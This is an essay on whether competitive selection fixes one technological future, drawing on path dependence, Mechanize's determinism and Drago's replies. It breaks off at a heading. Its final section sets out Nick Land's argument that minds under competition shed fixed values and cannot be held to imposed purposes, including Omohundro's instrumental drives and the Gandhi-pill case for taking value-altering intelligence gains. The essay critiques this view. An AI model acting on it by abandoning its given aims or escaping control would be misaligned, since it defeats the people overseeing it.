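# One selection pressure, several technological futures: whether some paths are preferable

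## What it means for one selection pressure to allow several paths

A selection pressure keeps or multiplies some variants and removes others according to how well they do on some measure. Organisms are the familiar case, but firms, technologies and sets of values also come in variants that spread or die out. Several writers on the long-run future hold that one such pressure drives technological development. On this view, whoever grows faster, fights better or thinks better displaces the rest, and technology moves in a direction nobody has chosen. Darker versions add that leisure, kindness or even consciousness will last only as long as they help in competition.

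That last step assumes that the contest has only one kind of winner. Almost everyone needs to earn a living, but that need doesn't determine whether a person becomes a nurse or a plumber. A pressure on technology might likewise allow several courses of development, some of which might keep more of what people value now than others.

### Fitness and admissible paths

Natural selection is the case theorists understand best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* lists three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. None of the conditions refers to genes. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives a cultural example: Polynesian explorers who set out for uninhabited islands in better boats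 would more often have lived to pass the design on. Theorists have applied the idea to cultural habits, the immune system and even quantum physics, but not everyone accepts these extensions.

Fitness is how well a variant does on the measure that the selection pressure applies. A variant can be fit without anyone having aimed at fitness, as the economist Armen Alchian argued about firms in 1950. Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) uses his words as its epigraph: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." The chapter opens with drivers leaving Chicago by many roads. If only one road has filling stations, every car still moving the next day will be on that road, whatever the driver's reasons for taking it. If three roads have filling stations, the pressure is the same, since a car without fuel still stops,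 but an observer who knows about the pressure can no longer say where a given driver will end up.

The problem has a simple formal statement. Let *x* stand for a path, meaning a course of technological development over time, including the route as well as the end state. Let F(*x*) be its fitness and let B be the highest fitness that any available path reaches. A path is admissible if it satisfies the selection pressure well enough not to be displaced by its rivals, which one can write as

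F(*x*) ≥ B − ε,

where ε is a margin, usually small. Let V(*x*) measure how much value the path contains, on whatever account of value one prefers. If V is the same for every admissible path, selection has settled everything that matters. If V differs among them, selection alone does not settle which is best, and the gap between the highest and the lowest V inside the admissible set is what people stand to gain or lose by steering. Alchian's criterion fits the same scheme with the line drawn at zero profit, although in a crowded market the line moves, because a rival's lower prices can turn a profit into a loss.

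The width of the margin depends heavily on time. If two economies' yearly growth rates differ by *d*, then after *t* years the faster one has grown e^(*dt*) times as much as the slower one. For a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, that factor is about 1.1 after a century, 2.7 after a thousand years and 22,000 after ten thousand. A handicap too small to notice in one lifetime could therefore be fatal if growth continues for that long and the larger economy can take over the smaller. If growth reaches a limit, or the smaller economy can defend what it already holds, the handicap stops compounding and the margin is wider.

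F is harder to define than the notation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* gives the example of one organism that has two offspring every year and another that has one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but over each pair of years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three, so the first grows faster. In some other conditions, selection favours the more variable type. The philosopher Robert Brandon's general formula therefore contains a term that biologists can fill in only after studying the particular case. Similarly, a claim that one technological path is the fittest means little without a specified period, environment and set of rivals.

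### Five ways for several paths to survive

One selection pressure most simply allows several paths when a trait makes no difference to fitness, as with the colour of a bakery's door. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, compared the functional design features of Polynesian canoes, which affect performance at sea, with symbolic ones. They concluded that natural selection had apparently slowed change in the functional features. A later survey, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, concludes more cautiously that decoration may well have changed more at random than structure, but that the effect of selection on structure is hard to separate from biases in what people choose to copy. This kind of freedom is less useful for preserving a value than it seems. A neutral trait can last indefinitely, but it can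 also drift away, because those who lose it face no competitive penalty.

Fitness may also have separate peaks, with less fit designs between them. A street can support a cheap takeaway and an expensive restaurant while a place halfway between them loses money. Small improvements take each business to its own peak and no further. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, which discusses the anthropologist Robert Boyd's theory of culture, notes that such local peaks can preserve traits that are worse than some distant alternative. But a lower peak is protected only against gradual change. A rival already at the higher peak can still displace the designs there, so a lower peak is admissible only if it comes within the margin or if the two never compete directly. The survey of Austronesian peoples reports a possible real case, in which a statistical analysis by Karin and Alon sorted societies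 into three types, based on competition for resources, mobility and exchange, and defence of resources. The types might reflect different local conditions, in which case they are weak evidence that a single environment supports all three.

The fitness of a choice can also depend on what everyone else is doing. Driving on the left, for example, is safe only where others do the same. Either rule persists once it is common, so there are two stable equilibria, and neither has to be better than the other. A social norm can likewise outlast the circumstances that made it useful, because people keep punishing those who break it. To represent such cases, F needs a second argument, F(*x*, *s*), where *s* is the state of the rest of the population.

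Variants can also persist side by side when their success depends on each other. If each of two types spreads when it is the rarer one, neither can eliminate the other. A related mechanism works within a single species. Suppose animals with two copies of gene variant A have fitness 0.9, those with two copies of variant *a* have fitness 0.8, and those with one of each have fitness 1. In the standard model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural selection, selection then keeps the population stable with A making up two thirds of the gene copies and *a* one third. Darwin used his theory to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower, which he thought encouraged crossing between plants. Selection maintains variety in these cases, although popular accounts expect it to leave only one type.

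Different routes can lead to the same end state. Two families may come to own identical houses, one by saving for twenty years and the other by cheating a cousin out of an inheritance. Because a path includes its route, these count as two paths, and V can differ between them even though the end state is the same. But competition continues along the way, so a gentler route that takes longer is admissible only if nobody overtakes those who choose it.

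Finally, winners may use their resources differently once the contest is over. Of two sisters with the same job and salary, one may spend her money on horses and the other may give hers to a hospital. This can happen on the scale of a civilisation only if the contest ends or leaves a surplus that the winners can spend without falling behind, and only if caring about how they would eventually use their resources did not slow them down earlier.

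### Which pressure, and whether there is only one

Writers who describe a single selection pressure disagree about what it is. Darwin's followers say it is reproduction. Others point to competition between states and economies. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, the philosopher Christopher Bertram argues that a higher level of technological development makes a culture or state more likely to survive both economic and military conflict. This is a claim about probability, so some less developed societies may last and some advanced ones may fall. The philosopher Nick Land treats intelligence as central.

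The most literal attempt at a single measure uses energy. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, trace the idea to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1886 described the struggle for existence as a struggle for low entropy, which for living things means usable energy. In 1922 Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through a system, within the system's constraints, and he thought this applied to humans too. In the 1950s the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton refined the idea into what Odum later called the maximum power principle, and they applied it to economies as well as organisms. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* surveys similar theories, including Eric Chaisson's, which places organisms and technological devices on one rising scale of energy flow per unit of mass.

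Odum and Pinkerton's favourite illustration was a pulley with a basket at each end, where a falling weight in one basket lifts a load in the other. A light load rises fast, but most of the energy is lost as heat when the heavy basket hits the ground. A load almost as heavy as the weight wastes little energy but rises very slowly. Let R be the load as a fraction of the driving weight. In the simplest version of the argument, efficiency is R and speed is proportional to 1 − R, so useful power is proportional to R(1 − R), which is greatest when R is one half.

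The curve is flat near its top, so quite different machines can produce nearly the same useful power. At R = 0.4, where the machine is fast and wasteful, and at R = 0.6, where it is slower and more frugal, the useful power is 0.24, which is within 4 per cent of the maximum of 0.25. If selection is for power and the margin is 4 per cent, both machines are admissible, along with everything between them.

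The same example also raises a doubt about whether there is a single pressure. Suppose that fuel is scarce and success depends on the total work done before it runs out. The frugal machine then does half as much work again as the wasteful one, because it turns 60 per cent of the fuel into work instead of 40. Lotka saw this difficulty, and suggested that the advantage goes to the economical organism where energy is limited and to the one that maximises throughput where it is abundant. Odum likewise expected selection to favour more efficient societies as fossil fuels decline. Hall and McWhirter accept both cases as instances of one principle, whose results depend on the constraints. But much of what the principle predicts then comes from the constraints, and a person who knows only that "energy is the pressure" cannot tell which kind of society it favours.

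The conflict between the other candidates is clearer. A society that has few children and educates them at great expense may grow richer while its population shrinks. A state may win a war by means that ruin its economy. Even within technology, the measure of success seems to vary by field. The blog essay *Innovation Is Not One Thing* argues that farming, weapons, medicines and software each evolve under different pressures.

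A defender of the single pressure can reply that growth, arms, intelligence and energy are all means to one thing, the ability to displace rivals. The reply is fair, but it risks being circular. If "the fittest" are defined as those that survive, then "the fittest survive" is true by definition and gives no information. Many philosophers of biology avoid this problem by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. An organism can be fit and still die young through bad luck, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. This makes the claim meaningful again, but it doesn't show that any one measurable quantity underlies the disposition in every case. The blank term in Brandon's formula suggests that none does.

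If there are in fact several selection pressures, they could allow more paths than a single pressure would, or fewer. Satisfying all of them at once is harder than satisfying one, which could reduce the number of paths. But if the pressures conflict, there may be no path that does best on all of them, and several may survive by doing well on different ones. Doubt about whether there is only one pressure therefore does not by itself support the view that several paths are possible, though it does weaken any argument that moves from "competition decides" to one particular future.

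### What a path might keep, and four examples

A path can preserve present values in at least three senses. Continuity of content is the degree to which later agents value what people value now. Continuity of process is the degree to which values change by steps, such as reflection and argument, that those who hold them would accept. Continuity of lineage is the degree to which later agents are, or descend from, the people and institutions that exist now.

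Lineage, process and content often don't continue together. A family whose grandchildren leave the church after years of honest argument keeps its lineage and much of the process but loses some of the content. If the government had taken the same children away and drilled them in a new creed, only the lineage would remain. Conquerors who adopt the laws and religion of the people they wiped out continue the content without the lineage. Each kind of continuity gives a different function V, and the path that scores highest on one may score poorly on another.

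Four imagined paths illustrate the differences. In the first, humans remain the main agents and enhance their bodies and minds, for instance through genetic changes or implants. In the second, people scan human brains in enough detail to run the minds on computers, and these emulated minds come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions. In the third, that role goes to artificial agents that were never human but are designed to carry human values forward. In the fourth, machines produce, trade and reinvest in an automated economy without the aim of carrying human values forward.

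Comparing the four paths on value assumes that all four are admissible, which nobody has shown. The assumption could easily be false. If an economy that spends nothing on human purposes outgrows the others by more than the margin allows, and can then absorb them, it is the only admissible path of the four, no matter how the others score on V.

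## Whether technology can develop in only one way

If competition lets only one course of development survive, there are no alternative paths to compare. Few writers go quite that far, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, come close. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely settled the course of civilisation. On this view, whatever people choose now, they will invent much the same things, by much the same steps and in a similar order. The three writers compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

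The essay is about AI, but most of its evidence comes from history. This fits the view in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, rather than about the machines.

### The case for a fixed course

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. People could not build telescopes until they had learned to grind lenses. Players of strategy games call this structure a tech tree, and Barnett and colleagues hold that people discover this tree rather than design it.

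The argument that technology can develop in only one way relies heavily on simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to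 train a language model as capable as GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Societies that developed without contact provide further evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids around a central square, used money, and lived under a monarch with a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare the eyes of vertebrates with those of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have the same main parts.

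Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts to restrict technologies. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press without stopping the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues then answer the usual counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and spread despite international efforts to contain them. They accept human cloning as an exception so far, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint shows little. They conclude that prevention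 fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is a narrower claim than the one they start with.

They think AI meets that condition. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. If each assisted worker produces *a* units and there are *H* workers, total output cannot exceed *aH*, while the output of robots grows with the number built. They conclude that tools that only assist people will lose to automation in the long run, and that any country that refuses to automate will fall far behind.

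### Competition as the mechanism

Technological determinism needs a mechanism that drives history in one direction. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He treats technological determinism as a family of claims, some about how far technology develops beyond anyone's control and others about how far it shapes society, and he grounds such claims in ordinary competition between groups.

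Suppose that one state has railways and a modern tax office, and its neighbour has neither. If these make the first state richer and stronger, its neighbour can copy them or risk losing trade, territory and perhaps its independence. Either way, the older arrangements become rarer, because the people who used them have given them up or can no longer defend them. After many such rivalries, the remaining societies will have similar tools and similar institutions for running them, even if no government wanted that result.

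*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, supports the claim that rivalry leads states to copy one another's technology. They observe that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and argue that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. A government may therefore adopt a technology it dislikes because one rival has it.

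Dafoe holds that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending chiefly on the scale of analysis, and does not conclude that choice is an illusion. Constructivists, who include many sociologists and historians of technology, emphasise how the interests and quarrels of particular groups shape a device. Somebody reading the minutes of a committee that designed a rifle will see personalities, budgets and compromises, while somebody comparing armies over three centuries will see nearly all of them take up firearms.

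The mechanism also constrains a society only to the extent that its rivals put pressure on it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that the Amish still exist and that Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. Neither case refutes Dafoe's mechanism. The Amish live inside a powerful state that defends them, so they face little of the military competition that would punish their choice of technology. But the cases show that how much less efficient than its neighbours a society can be and still survive depends partly on politics, because a larger power or a treaty can protect it from conquest.

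### Whether somebody will invent it

Determinists often treat as one claim the ideas that somebody will invent a technology, that people will use it in one particular form, and that it will determine what a society values. With the telephone, these are separate questions: whether anyone would have built one without Bell, whether private companies or the state would run the network, and whether cheap calls would change what people owe to distant relatives. Evidence on one may have no bearing on the others.

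Simultaneous invention is mainly evidence that inventions do not depend on particular inventors. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray would probably have introduced the telephone at about the same time. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country and drew on the same science, so their case does not show that a world with a different science would have reached the same device. Lists of multiple discoveries also include only things that somebody discovered, so a useful machine that no one ever thought of cannot appear as a counterexample.

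Comparing separated societies avoids the first of these problems, and the record is mixed. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, takes up Mechanize's example of the wheel. He notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain the absence by a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that wheelbarrows and handcarts need none, and that the Incas loaded goods on to llamas without harnessing them to carts. He also cites the ancient Greeks, who in the second century BC built a geared astronomical calculator whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD.

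Determinists can answer that wheels and gears arrived everywhere in the end. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since any absence can count as a delay. He says the same of the narrower rule, because if a society forgoes a technology, one can always say afterwards that its advantage was not decisive. His complaint is fair unless determinists name in advance a technology, how large its advantage must be, and the date by which it must be adopted. Barnett and colleagues come closest to this when they predict full automation, but they give no date.

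The same technology can also have very different effects in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it laborious to use, and printing transformed Europe first.

The answer depends largely on which societies count as evidence. Robert Heilbroner, an economic historian, thought that technical change became more systematic once capitalism supplied an "economic force field", so that nineteenth-century America is a better guide than ancient China or Rome. Determinists can then attribute ancient exceptions to weak competition. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, warns against using such distinctions to discard awkward cases. If a civilisation is by definition a society with writing, monuments and bureaucrats, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. Cahokia became a complex and dominant hierarchical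 society without writing. The archaeological record is also a biased sample. In the second century AD the Kushans built wooden towers several hundred feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

Heilbroner's point is still somewhat useful for forecasting. If competition between firms and states has become stronger, the unused Mesoamerican wheel is weak evidence that a modern economy would ignore something as useful. It is better evidence against the general claim that useful technologies are always adopted.

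The evidence from bans is also biased, because Barnett and colleagues chose mostly bans that failed. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. Many still need study, and some may involve technologies for which there was little demand. Even nuclear weapons, Mechanize's main example, are mixed evidence, because no agreement prevented their invention but only nine states have them.

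In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy adapts a question from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould: if we could rewind history and run it again, how similar would the technology be? Clancy expects large differences. Inventors combine existing components, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. With 100 components, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so researchers can try only some of them, and whatever gets an early lead tends to attract further work. But the useful combinations may be few, many routes may lead to the same regularities in nature, and human inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. He concludes that policy can probably do much to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually. Researchers can test the same question more directly, though on a smaller scale,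 by replaying evolution in the laboratory.

The strongest defensible claim about inevitable invention is roughly that somebody will very probably build a technology eventually if it offers a large, fast advantage, has no close substitute and is within reach of many independent groups. But "eventually" can mean centuries, and it assumes that civilisation lasts. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. A different decision might have led to a nuclear war, and any forecast of later technologies would then have needed revising.

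The timing and order of inventions can matter even when the final list is the same. A country is better off getting good cyberdefences before it faces new cyberweapons than afterwards. Drago calls deliberately pursuing such an order "differential technological development". He argues that offensive tools do not, in principle, have to come first.

### Whether it must take a particular form

The claim that people will use a technology in one particular form fails more clearly, and economists can say under what conditions it fails. A simple lottery that mathematicians call a Pólya urn illustrates the idea. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process.

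The first draw is equally likely to be red or white. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one white, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the chances of two reds, two whites and one of each are all 1/3. In longer runs, too, every possible number of reds is equally likely. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the chance of *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1). In any single run the share of red settles down, because one more ball hardly changes the proportions in an urn that already holds many. But it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and a person who knows the rule and the starting balls still cannot predict where.

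The economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies ends more abruptly, with one technology taking the whole market. In the version set out by Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers replace worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order, with either technology A or technology B. Half are R-agents, who start out preferring A, and half are S-agents, who start out preferring B. Both technologies improve with use. If *n*_A and *n*_B people have already chosen A and B, an S-agent gets

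*a*_S + *s* *n*_A from A, and *b*_S + *s* *n*_B from B,

where *b*_S is greater than *a*_S and *s* is the gain from each earlier adoption. R-agents have corresponding payoffs with the preference reversed. An S-agent abandons B as soon as A's lead, *n*_A − *n*_B, exceeds (*b*_S − *a*_S)/*s*.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives figures adapted from Arthur. A technology with no adopters is worth 10 to buyers who prefer it and 8 to the others, and every ten adoptions add 1 to its value. The critical lead, at which extra adoptions offset the difference of 2, is therefore 2/0.1, or 20. Until one technology gets that far ahead, its lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each purchase. Once A's lead passes 20, buyers who prefer B also buy A, and the lead can only grow. It takes about 440 purchases on average for one technology to pass the critical lead, and either is equally likely to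 win.

A real advantage makes a technology more likely to win but does not guarantee it. Suppose that S-agents are less attached to their favourite, so that A locks in with a lead of 11 while B still needs a lead of 21. By the standard formula for such random walks, A wins with probability 21/(11 + 21), or about two times in three. B wins the rest of the time, and an observer who then assumed that the winner must have been the stronger candidate would be wrong.

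If technologies get worse as more people use them, the effects of chance events cancel out. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. When one technology gains a lead, buyers turn to its rival, and market shares return to a predictable balance. Whether several outcomes are possible therefore depends on how a technology's costs and benefits change as more people adopt it, which people can often measure.

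Arthur defines a small event as one outside the observer's knowledge, such as a dog running into the road on the day an island's first drivers choose which side to drive on. Such an event may still have a cause, so in a philosopher's sense the outcome might have been fixed all along. But it would not have been fixed by physical constraints and economic incentives, which Barnett and colleagues rely on.

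Lock-in can also leave everybody with the worse technology. Suppose that A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each buyer in turn chooses A, although after 90 adoptions A is worth only 19 and B would have been worth 31. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo this, and that buyers who rationally anticipate each other's choices can make lock-in worse.

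The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that markets often make such mistakes, objected that somebody could profit by preventing them. If a company owned B, it could sell below cost at first and raise its price later. With the figures above, the company would have to give the first buyer 6 units to match A, the next one slightly less, and nothing after twenty sales, for a total of 63 units. By the ninetieth sale, B would be worth 21 units more to each buyer than an A that nobody had adopted, so the company could recover its money quickly. The objection works if someone owns the better technology, knows that it will be better and can afford the early losses. Puffert replies that people rarely have such foresight about new technologies, and that nobody knew the later payoffs in the cases that interest Arthur.

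The argument over the QWERTY keyboard was largely about these conditions. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David attributed the layout's success to an accident of teaching. Its designers had arranged the keys partly to stop an early machine from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David thought the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was better and that the market had shut it out.

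Liebowitz and Margolis answered in 1990 that the experiments in Dvorak's favour were dubious. On the evidence they preferred, Dvorak was at most 2 to 6 per cent more efficient, and retraining typists could never pay for itself. They also argued that typewriter makers could have offered training on rival layouts. Puffert, who reviews the exchange, accepts their criticism of the experiments but finds that they never addressed David's account of the typing schools and gave no evidence that makers offered such training when QWERTY took over.

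Evidence that Dvorak is little faster than QWERTY does not help the determinist. If Dvorak were twice as fast, QWERTY's survival would be a striking case of lock-in protecting a poor design. But if the difference is only a few per cent, selection for typing speed could hardly have favoured one over the other, and either layout could have become standard. About forty keys can be arranged in some 8 × 10^47 ways. Most are presumably bad, but there is no reason to suppose that the best is much better than the next thousand.

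Railways are a less disputed example. George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert, engineers have usually favoured broader gauges, yet more than half of the world's track now has Stephenson's gauge. New lines had to connect with old ones, and railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once.

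Keyboards and gauges are minor details, though, and a determinist could concede every such case and still say that the large choices are fixed. Energy is a better test. In 2016, Philippe Aghion and several other economists published a study of car makers' patents that separated combustion engines from cleaner alternatives such as electric and hybrid cars. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, shifted towards the cleaner technologies, while firms with a history of combustion patents tended to keep patenting combustion technology. Past choices and fuel prices, which governments can change through taxes, thus both influenced the direction of research.

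Drago makes a similar argument about renewable electricity. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while both were uncompetitive, and growing production brought the cost down until they could compete with fossil fuels. In a hypothetical case, if a technology's cost falls by a fifth each time total production doubles, then after ten doublings it costs about 11 per cent of what it did. A technology that started at five times its rival's price would end at about half of it, if the rival's price stayed the same. Investment of this kind can turn a path that would have lost into an admissible one. Solar panels might eventually have become cheap without subsidies, but a delay of several decades would have meant a different climate.

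Drago hopes to do the same for AI that helps people work rather than replacing them. He expects such tools to have more individual customers than full automation does, and so to improve faster. He also thinks that systems trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person could do some tasks better than a general model. This is the weakest part of his reply, because human working hours would still limit output even if assistive tools improved faster at first, and because he was describing the systems of 2025 when he judged such tools more useful than autonomous agents. He admits that they may not stay competitive on every task and that he cannot guarantee success. He also expects the opportunity to shrink, because people who have lost their jobs cannot buy tools that would help them keep working.

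Even if full automation prevails, its form remains partly open, because people still have to settle who owns the machines, how many companies control them, and what they are for. The argument about the thousand robots gives a reason to expect robots, but not to expect any particular owner.

### Whether it fixes what people value

Technology influences values, and some of the people most convinced of this reject Mechanize's conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean* gives farming as an example. Wheat suits separate family farms, while rice needs irrigation that a larger group has to pay for and control. Ploughing favours physical strength, whereas in societies that farmed with hoes, women could do more of the valuable work, and these societies became less patriarchal. If such claims are right, a change in technology can alter how people regard authority, family and the sexes without anyone arguing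 for the new views.

Rice and wheat farming count against the idea that competition leads to a single set of values. Both crops feed large populations, and both kinds of society have lasted a very long time. They share the same need for food but hold different values. Climate and soil explain much of the choice of crop, so a given village may never have had two options. Across humanity as a whole, however, the pressure to produce food allowed more than one kind of society.

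Mechanize's own comparison gives even less support to the idea of a fixed set of values. Barnett and colleagues stress the similarity of Aztec and Spanish institutions, but also mention that the two peoples worshipped different gods and kept different traditions. After ten thousand years of separate development, both had agriculture, taxation and monarchy, but these apparently did not determine their religion. Religion may matter less to survival than taxation does, which would allow societies with different values to compete successfully.

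The route to a shared end can also matter. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of independence from Britain, which it argues was bound to come to the larger colonies sooner or later. The United States fought for it early, and made free speech a priority while writing its founding laws. Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully. When India became independent, millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. These countries already differed greatly in size, wealth and population, so one cannot attribute all their later differences to the route. But the deaths in India, at least, were part of the route itself, and a comparison based only on whether each country became independent would leave them out.

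In another article, which Drago quotes, Barnett discusses what technology leaves undecided about an automated future. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize nevertheless expects most people to live well, because states already redistribute a great deal of income and would probably share the wealth from automation too. It cites Qatar as a rich state that looks after its citizens without depending on their labour. Drago doubts that most people would benefit, replying that in most states living off oil and similar resources, the rulers prosper while ordinary people suffer. Qatar and these other states get their wealth from much the same source but treat their people very differently.

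## Whether selection for intelligence also settles what is valued

A farming society can change its religion and keep its ploughs, which suggests that competition over technology does not fully determine what people value. The philosopher Nick Land, who treats intelligence as the central selection pressure, argued in blog essays from the 2010s that competition between minds eventually determines what they want as well as what they can do. If he is right, every admissible path leads to agents that want more intelligence for its own sake, and present values last only as long as they help increase it.

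### Land's argument

Land wrote in fragments, but his argument has roughly four steps:

1. Tools tend to replace the purposes they served. A man who saves money to buy a house may end up caring mainly about the money.
2. All final aims began as means. Animals enjoy food, sex and exploration because these helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, and Land sees no other source of final aims in nature.
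3. Some means, such as staying alive and gathering resources, help with almost any aim, and greater intelligence improves all of them. A mind that refuses to revise its values limits how far it can improve its own thinking, so it loses to a mind that accepts revision.
4. In a long enough contest, intelligence is therefore the only final aim that lasts.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already described the means that are useful for many different goals, and he expected advanced AI systems to pursue them whatever else they wanted. Land goes further and holds that these means are the only real aims. He also thinks that nobody can keep a powerful mind working for a purpose imposed from outside. Human brains evolved to spread genes, yet people invented contraception. He adds that Moses's commandments were only slightly more successful at controlling people. Land does not claim that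 the outcome will be good for humans.

Means sometimes become ends, as money does for misers, but most people who own a hammer never come to love hammering. Selection has turned means into many different ends, including music, friendship and puzzles, and their origin gives no reason to expect the list to shrink to one. People still desire sex when they use contraception, so a desire can continue after people separate it from the function that explains it. But modern contraceptives are too recent to show how long this can last under selection.

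Land's conclusion depends mostly on the claim that a mind with fixed values must lose. But a chess player who never asks whether winning is worthwhile can still study openings, and may beat a rival who spends months doubting it. For Land to be right, keeping an aim fixed has to slow learning about other things enough to make the mind lose.

Even if every surviving mind wanted more intelligence, those minds could still want different things. As some of Land's critics point out, there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to learn and many ways for a mind to grow. A mind that wants to understand more still has to choose whether to study prime numbers or beetles, and whether to work alone or with others. It can also want things besides intelligence. Two friends who hope to keep surprising each other forever have a reason to keep learning, but they also want the friendship.

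### The Gandhi pill

Land illustrates the choice by adapting an older thought experiment, in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes murder and can foresee what he would do after taking it. The story shows why an agent with almost any aim has a reason to protect that aim. Land thinks this version avoids the difficult case, since Gandhi knows in advance how the pill would change him. In Land's version, the pill vastly increases Gandhi's intelligence but may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill can follow the reasoning that leads to them.

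Land says Gandhi can either take the pill, which expresses what Land calls the will to think, or refuse it and so trust something above intelligence as a guide to action. Land considers refusal self-defeating because Gandhi has to think in order to decide, and by thinking he has already accepted the authority of thought. But relying on thought to make a decision does not commit anyone to acquiring as much intelligence as possible regardless of the consequences. Someone who thinks carefully about a drug that would sharpen his concentration but might make him cruel can decline it without contradicting himself.

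Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of AI, reviewed Land's essays and was inclined to take the pill. One reader of her review objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could also first work out what it means to subvert a value, or which methods of thinking lead to correct answers in philosophy. People already make similar choices. Four years at university may change a student's opinions, but she can argue with her teachers and leave if she dislikes what is happening to her.

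Taylor replied that the pill was not very realistic, and that thinking for long about ethics would itself change people's values. The reader answered that it might not, since some people conclude that there are no moral facts and decide to keep the values they have. A defender of Land pointed out that the thought experiment stipulates changes that the earlier Gandhi could neither understand nor share. He added that people today should be glad that early humans did not refuse a similar bargain. The stipulation excludes gentler options from the thought experiment, but whether they exist in reality depends on what methods of increasing intelligence people can find.

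Land's practical argument is that cautious minds will lose, but how far they fall behind depends on when they are cautious. If Gandhi spends ten years looking for a safer pill and does not grow, while a rival takes the first pill and grows by 3 per cent a year, he ends up about a quarter smaller than the rival. He stays at that proportion if he then grows at the same rate. If he instead immediately takes a safer pill that lets him grow by only 2.7 per cent a year, he is about a quarter smaller after a century and has roughly a twentieth of the rival's size after a thousand years. Caution therefore sets him back much less in the long run if it comes at the start. It still fails if the rival can use a ten-year lead to conquer everyone else.

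### The orthogonality thesis

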